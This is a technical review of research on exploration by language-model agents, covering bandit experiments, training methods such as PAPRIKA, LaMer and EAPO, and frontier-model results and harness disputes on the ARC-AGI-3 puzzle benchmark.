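In a second task, the model recommended films to users with different tastes. Flash won none of its comparisons before training and 28.6% after it. When a program also supplied LinUCB's reward estimate and exploration bonus for every film, the trained model won 89.3%, close to LinUCB's 96.4%. But the program did most of the computation in that case, because the model only had to add two numbers per film and pick the film with the largest sum.

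To find out whether regret was sublinear, Nie and colleagues fitted each agent's regret curve with

f(T) = λ (log T)^α / Δ + βT + λ₂

where Δ is the gap between the two best arms and α, β, λ and λ₂ are fitted. A β above zero means that regret has a linear part. The fine-tuned Flash had sublinear regret by this measure, while the small Gemma models remained linear with nearly every method. However, β alone can mislead. Around T pulls, (log T)^α grows like T raised to the power α/ln T, so at 1,000 pulls a curve with α = 7 is almost a straight line even if β is zero. Nie and colleagues therefore look for a small α as well. The fit still describes only the pulls they observed.

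### Knowing UCB without following it

Copying UCB would be unnecessary if a model could apply what it knows about the algorithm. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model family from 2024. They asked the model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute every arm's score and act on the scores. It identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations, but after a correct calculation it pulled that arm only 21% of the time. 58% of the time, it instead pulled the arm with the highest score among those it had already tried, which the paper calls a greedy choice.

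By this definition, a greedy choice differs from UCB's choice only if the highest score belongs to an untried arm. Most of the gap between knowing and doing therefore came from the models' failure to try new arms. They also left arms untried when they played without these instructions. Over 50 pulls with ten arms, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 6.5 arms on average, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried four. The models tried hardly any new arms after the first ten pulls.

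The smallest model also repeated an action up to 96% of the time when that action filled much of the record, even if the rewards were low. The largest model did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this repetition comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue the patterns in a text.

A simple remedy was to try every arm once before the model took over. The largest model then had almost as little regret as UCB, so it could use the results well enough once it had them, at least over 50 pulls.

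### Reward from a single run

Schmied and colleagues next trained the two smaller models on bandit rewards. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then named an arm, and a version of PPO reinforced both the reasoning and the choice if the rewards that followed were high. Regret fell for both models. After 30,000 updates, the share of arms that the smallest model tried had also risen by 12 percentage points, though UCB still explored more.

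After 10,000 updates, however, the model tried fewer arms than before training. Norman and Clune's account of how training on total reward suppresses exploration would predict this drop, but here the model recovered. Training with a bonus of 1 for each arm's first pull raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70% and lowered regret further.

Imitation still worked better on these bandits. The smallest model, fine-tuned on 32,000 UCB runs, had about the same regret as UCB. Duan and colleagues had seen the same advantage with recurrent networks trained to imitate the Gittins rule.

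Written reasoning also mattered. Without it, the smallest model barely matched its untrained version with reasoning, even after reward training. Doubling the reasoning limit to 512 tokens brought the smallest model level with the fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model, but this makes training slow because a single run of 50 pulls can then take about 25,000 tokens.

### Ten kinds of guessing games

For most tasks, developers have no equivalent of UCB for a model to imitate. PAPRIKA, the method introduced in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang et al., 2025), instead trains a model on its own better attempts. It uses ten groups of text tasks that require the agent to gather information, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and customer service.

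Tajwar and colleagues have Llama 3.1 8B make 20 attempts at most tasks, with enough randomness for the attempts to differ. They pair the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen one that failed or took much longer. They fine-tune the model on the successful attempts, then train it to make the better attempt in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. A question that rules out many possibilities shortens the game, so it tends to appear in the preferred attempts even though the model gets no bonus for exploring.

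Training on about 22,500 attempts raised the model's average success rate across the ten groups by a relative 47%. Tajwar and colleagues then left one group at a time out of training and tested the model on it. For a bandit in which the agent has 20 pulls and then names the best arm, training on the other nine groups raised the success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. The improvement in Mastermind was minimal.

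Some of the gain on the bandit may not come from better exploration. Tajwar and colleagues counted badly formatted answers as failures in the bandit group, so learning to follow the format would also raise a model's score. The group had only one test task. The score also depends on the final answer, so a higher score could come from choosing better pulls or from making better use of their results. This distinction mattered in the button game of Guiomar and colleagues.

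### Reward across several attempts

PAPRIKA's model learns to succeed within one episode. LaMer, the method in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, extends the RL² idea to language models by giving the agent up to three episodes at the same task. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next episode starts from the same initial state. If g_n is the discounted reward from episode n, training credits an action in episode n with

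(later reward in the same episode) + γ g_(n+1) + γ² g_(n+2) + …

up to the last episode, with γ = 0.6 in the main experiments. The reflections are trained too, on the reward from the episode that follows.

The model was Qwen3-4B. The strongest comparison method, GiGPO, makes many independent attempts and reinforces those that went better than the rest. Both methods used 24 attempts per task in each update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its episodes have to run one after another. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

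| Task | GiGPO, one attempt | GiGPO, up to three | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, a simulated online shop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better after that. AdA, by contrast, showed no sign of giving up early reward to learn more. LaMer's objective makes the sacrifice worthwhile. If a success is worth 1 on the first attempt, γ on the second and γ² on the third, the Minesweeper results are worth

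LaMer: 0.441 + 0.223γ + 0.080γ²

GiGPO: 0.520 + 0.029γ + 0.002γ²

LaMer's total is higher once γ exceeds about 0.36. Among the values tested, a γ of 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, and about 0.9 worked best in Minesweeper.

Some of the improvement does not come from exploration. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the agent sees the whole board from the start, so a failed attempt reveals nothing hidden and the gain must come from correcting planning mistakes. Performance also depends on what the agent keeps in memory. In Minesweeper, keeping only the reflections, rather than both the reflections and the full records of earlier episodes, raised success from 74.4% to 80.5%, while keeping only the records lowered it to 69.5%.

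LaMer also performed better on unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent trained on four types of chores and was then tested on two others. It succeeded in 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and in 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. The new chores combine familiar steps, so this is an easier test than one on a kind of game left out of training entirely.

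### Why training undervalues exploratory actions

Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, object that agents such as LaMer explore even in situations they already understand. In their tests on Android phone tasks, simply telling an agent to try alternatives lowered the success rate in 8 of 12 combinations of model and training method.

Exploration-aware policy optimisation (EAPO) addresses a problem in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that scores an action by how far its return is above or below a group average. Suppose a phone agent is looking for a setting. If it guesses which menu holds the setting, it is right half the time, for an average return of 0.5. It can instead open a menu, look, go back and then choose correctly. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the informed choice then has a return of 1, and the exploratory tap two steps earlier has a return of 0.81.

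Exploring is better than guessing. But if all actions on that screen form one group, the average includes the informed choices, which are possible only after exploring. The average therefore rises as the agent explores more often. Once the agent explores in more than 62% of attempts, the average exceeds 0.81 and the exploratory tap gets a negative score.

Guesses would score even lower, which would preserve the balance in very large groups. But with 16 attempts per group, there may soon be no guesses left to receive the larger penalty, and the update then only makes exploring less likely. EAPO therefore groups actions by how many times the agent has already visited the screen, so the exploratory tap is compared only with other first-visit actions, whose average score in this example cannot exceed 0.81. When Hua and colleagues removed this grouping, both exploration and success rose at first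 and then collapsed.

EAPO also rewards exploration directly. A learned model estimates how well the agent's current notes support success from a given screen. The exploratory reward is the larger of this estimate and γ² times the estimate with the next screen added to the notes. At γ = 0.9, looking at another screen increases the reward only if it raises the estimate by more than about 23%. The agent first learns to return to the previous screen, so the method suits menus better than actions that cannot be undone, such as sending a message.

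With 4-billion-parameter models, EAPO succeeded in 79.6% of the Android tasks, compared with 61.5% for LaMer, and in 60.8% of the Webshop tasks, compared with 43.8%. The size of the Webshop lead is doubtful, because the LaMer paper reports 67.8% on a first attempt with a model of the same size. The two papers' test conditions must therefore differ considerably. The collapse without separate groups is better evidence for the mechanism than the comparison with LaMer.

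### When experience replaces looking

An agent that works in the same environment for a long time should need to explore less. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, examined whether it also stops exploring too early. They gave Qwen3.5-9B sequences of different assignments in four software environments. Between assignments, the agent could keep earlier attempts in its context, update its weights with GRPO, or do both. The agent was scored on each assignment before learning from it.

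The table gives success rates as percentages. Here, the best attempt from each round is kept, successful or not, until the context is full.

| Environment | No adaptation | Weight updates | Context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 13.4 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 39.9 |
| Phone-style apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 62.6 | 69.4 |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 48.0 | 55.9 |
| Database | 28.5 | 33.1 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
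| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 43.5 | 49.8 |

Keeping only successful attempts worked better still, with an average of 49.4% from context alone and 51.6% with weight updates.

With earlier attempts in its context, the agent searched the code less, surveyed the laboratory less and almost stopped consulting the apps' documentation. Most of this is sensible, since the documentation doesn't change between assignments. But in the database environment, the agent increasingly submitted its answer without running any query, although each assignment needed a different query. Having earlier attempts in context did not by itself raise the success rate there.

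Adding weight updates brought back the checks that depend on the current assignment, but not the lookups. The agent queried the database again before answering, reran tests after editing code and read back its changes in the apps. This recovery seems to depend on training with reward. When the model instead learned to imitate its own predictions made with hindsight, most of these checks did not recover as much, and the effect on success was mixed.

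It is less clear whether the checks caused the higher success rate. In one assignment, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. With context alone, it succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts and once asked the roommates for $31.25 each without checking. With weight updates as well, it succeeded in all 16 attempts but inspected the result in only 44% of them, so better first answers must account for part of the gain. To settle the question, Mirtaheri and colleagues propose experiments that force or forbid the checks.

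### Does any of this amount to curiosity?

Tajwar and colleagues call an agent curious if it gathers the information a task requires and no more. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, want to reserve the word for something more demanding. They argue that current language-model agents explore stochastically. The weights define a fixed function from context to output, and methods such as a higher temperature or a search over several answers change only how a program samples from that function. A curious agent, in their account, has to

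- predict how the environment will respond to its actions,
- improve these predictions through its current interactions,
- choose actions by how much it expects them to improve the predictions, and
- keep the improvement after the original observations have left the context.

For open-ended research, they add that the agent must choose its own questions.

The results on models not trained to explore largely support this diagnosis. Raising the temperature made Llama try more arms but also kept it pulling poor ones, and Gemma could calculate which arm was worth trying and still not try it. Agents trained with LaMer made more varied attempts than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but by the standard of Amayuelas and colleagues, such variety is not evidence of curiosity.

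Fixed weights are a weaker argument against directed exploration, because UCB is also a fixed rule and its exploration is directed. The recurrent network of Wang and colleagues had fixed weights and no curiosity reward, yet it pulled the informative arm first in the eleven-armed bandit. Amayuelas and colleagues partly concede the point, accepting that learning in context may meet the first two requirements and that a network might meet the others internally, though no one has demonstrated this.

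To test the third requirement, they propose offering the agent actions with similar value for the task and checking whether it prefers the more informative one. The preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the curiosity signal. An agent trained only on total reward has no separate signal to remove, so it could pass the first half of this test but not the second. EAPO has a separate signal, and removing it made exploration ineffective. But that signal estimates success at the task, not improvement in predicting the environment, so EAPO would not qualify either.

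The requirement to retain what was learned concerns a separate ability from exploration. An agent can explore a 500-pull bandit almost perfectly and forget everything afterwards, and the database agent stopped querying even though it had retained plenty of experience. Weight updates can preserve experience beyond the context window, but the reward for correct answers probably led the agent to query again.

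The eleven-armed bandit would also be a useful test for fine-tuned language models. If the prompt explains what the informative arm's payout reveals, a model that plans what to learn should pull that arm first, while a model that has learned to copy UCB or vary its choices has no particular reason to.

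## Frontier models in unfamiliar grid games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. Bandits are easier in this respect because the prompt tells the model to collect reward by choosing arms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI competitions, released the games in March 2026, when the best language models scored below 1%. By November, several scored above 97%. The models had improved, and they could now also keep their reasoning from one move to the next.

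### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no numbers, letters or recognisable pictures, and the player isn't told the rules. A language model receives each grid as text, along with the current level.

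Every game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has already discovered with new mechanics. This resembles a block of episodes in which the layout changes after each success but the earlier rules still apply. The player therefore can't just repeat the winning moves and has to know why they worked. Luck doesn't help much either, because apart from some opening levels, the developers accepted a level only if random play solved it at most once in 10,000 tries.

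Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. It published 25 games as a demonstration and held back 110 harder ones. It tests commercial models on 55 of these, the semi-private set, and uses the other 55 for its competition.

### Scoring actions against a human baseline

For each level that the agent completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

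where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. An unfinished level scores 0. Only actions in the game count, so the agent can think for as long as it likes between moves.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, and the game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

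(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 ≈ 47%

The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Like cumulative regret, this score penalises exploration, because it counts the actions the agent takes to learn the rules. But regret compares the agent with one that already knows the task, while the human baseline includes people's own exploration, so an agent can score 100% even if it made many moves that an informed player would have skipped. The score also depends on a ratio, whereas regret is a sum of losses. Ten actions above the baseline lower the score by 75 points on a level with a baseline of 10, but by only 17 points when the baseline is 100.

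Extra actions lower the score less on early levels because those levels carry less weight. If an agent otherwise matches the baseline, taking twice as many actions on the first of five levels lowers its score for the game by 5 points, while doing so on the last level lowers it by 25. Taking extra actions on the first level is therefore worthwhile if the discoveries save actions later. However, the foundation doesn't tell the models how it scores them, and it stops a run when a model has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

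A score of 100% is also well above what most people achieve. OpenAI (2026), in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Someone who finishes every level in 1.5 times the baseline number of actions scores 44%, and many testers didn't finish.

### What the early replays showed

At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, and three models from other companies scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Opus 4.7 (0.18%), did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of the public games to find out why.

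Most often, the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key turned the bucket, and by step 6 it had observed another key apply paint, but it never combined the two.

Completing a level could also reinforce a wrong hypothesis. In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

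GPT-5.5 had more trouble settling on a theory. In a game about mirrored movement, it described the mirror effect correctly, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Models playing bandits fail in similar ways, either committing to an arm too early or trying all arms about equally often until the end.

The analysis of GPT-5.5 is less certain because its ordinary runs didn't return its reasoning. ARC Prize used separate runs that prompted the model to explain itself, and the model may have played differently in the scored runs.

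### Retained reasoning and compaction

Poor memory may partly explain why GPT-5.5 changes its conclusions. OpenAI investigated similar problems in GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in July 2026, and traced many of them to the harness. A harness is the software around a language model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do at each step.

ARC Prize's standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit at one character per cell. One of the public levels takes people about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of a level before finishing it.

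OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the context, and the other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

When old grids drop out of the context, the agent may lose its only record of what a button does and have to press the button again. Losing old reasoning removes no evidence about the game, so a perfect reasoner could work everything out again from the remaining record. But a real model may reach a different conclusion each time and abandon a plan halfway through. The DPT agent in the corridor, which chose between left and right afresh at every step, had the same problem.

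OpenAI's observations fit this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol thought less before each move and followed more coherent strategies when its reasoning was retained. The published scores cover both settings together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score must have come from failing to use its discoveries rather than failing to make them. Even with both settings, it scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

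### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize tested it with the standard harness and with a new one, the Provider Adapter, which retains reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
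|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, both in the standard harness, which discards the model's private reasoning after every move. Retained reasoning therefore can't explain Astra's higher score.

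The effort setting hardly mattered with the adapter. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, it reasoned in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The score hardly reflects the size of this lead, because the formula gives no credit for efficiency beyond 1.15 times the baseline. Frontier models tended to play about as efficiently as people once they understood the mechanics, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more exploratory actions than people even in games it could solve.

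Astra's 99.9% result was expensive, at about $342 per game if ARC Prize ran each of the 55 games once. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

### Symbolic notes and game-specific programs

Under the standard harness, Astra had to decide what to carry forward in its notes. It developed a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans. In a game with adjustable coloured mechanisms, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was an ordered plan for the mechanisms in colours 8 and 10. Another note gave the coordinates of the controls, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In a different game, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

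A note like this replaces a grid of 4,096 cells with a few dozen characters. In the bandit experiments with GPT-4, a program had to prepare the summary that helped the model, while Astra itself chose what to record. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% suggests that Astra's notes still did not fully replace its private reasoning.

Some harnesses also let a model write and run code. In one of them, PRO-LONG, Astra built programs for a maze game with guards. It started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the grid.

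Older models could also do well with such help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against the record and uses it to plan. Without weight updates, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored about 99%. These scores overstate performance on a first attempt, because games that scored below 80 were rerun with a stronger model or setting, and the better result counted.

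The same approach works with much less computing power. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that ran a compressed open model on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tested its ideas about a game in short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts. These files remained available after the context window filled, so the agent could continue from its earlier findings. The model's weights did not change in response to the test games, and the agent had no separately trained exploration policy. The best entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

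*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56% in the final results of 4 December. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* rules reserve it for an agent that scores 100%. More elaborate harnesses don't always help. In an earlier round, one of the three winning entries achieved its best score with all its extra components switched off (ARC Prize, 2026).

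### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported only the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. Many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The technology news site TNW objected in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two figures come from different tests. It also pointed out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points.

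ARC Prize's original position was that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help with a new task, and that every model should face the same minimal interface. It had hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that success with a specially built harness doesn't transfer to new games. But neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness did transfer to one new game, though not to the other.

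OpenAI argues that a test always measures the model together with its settings, and that the fairest settings are the ones developers use in practice. The Decoder's article *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, as seeing "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings. He considers the differences acceptable if companies report their settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

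The choice affects the ranking as well as the scores. The higher figures below are from ARC Prize's *Results* page, and the standard ones are from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter seems the more natural test of how well a model explores. People remember their own thoughts between moves, and retained reasoning contains only what the model worked out itself. But if a harness includes strategies for these particular games, its developers have done part of the discovery.

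The standard harness measures a narrower but useful ability, deciding what to write down for later. It also leaves notes that researchers can read. With the adapter, ARC Prize can't see the reasoning state that Astra carries forward, so it is harder to tell why the model tried a particular action.

### Noise, changing rules and other untested problems

The models may have trained on similar games, even though these particular games are new to them. ARC Prize believes that companies' training data densely covered its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's standard numbering of colours although the prompt didn't mention it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games share few mechanics with the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder. Training on similar games could still have taught a model which experiments to try first. That would be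 a learned prior like DPT's, and the score doesn't distinguish it from a more general ability to explore.

ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. If an action always has the same effect in the same situation, one observation can refute a rule. Frieder's list of ruled-out hypotheses and Astra's program for checking predictions both benefit from this. If a button worked only 80% of the time, the correct rule for it would fail one check in five, and an agent that discarded rules after a single failure would soon discard that rule.

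Agents need more trials when rewards are noisy. In the bandit where GPT-4 got stuck, with payout probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an agent must pull the best arm and one other about 32 times each before the best has a 95% chance of showing the higher average. Astra's results don't show whether it would collect that much evidence or settle on an arm after a few lucky pulls.

Fixed goals also make it easier to know when to stop searching. The agent can clearly tell when it has completed a level, and the game then moves on. A bandit agent that has found a good arm still has to decide whether to look for a better one, and a Frozen Lake agent that has found a route has to decide whether to look for a shorter one.

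The rules of a game don't stop applying without notice, and nobody falsifies what the agent sees. A wrong move wastes only a few actions, and some games let the player undo it. But an agent exploring a company's live database could do permanent damage with one experiment, so it would also have to judge which experiments are safe.
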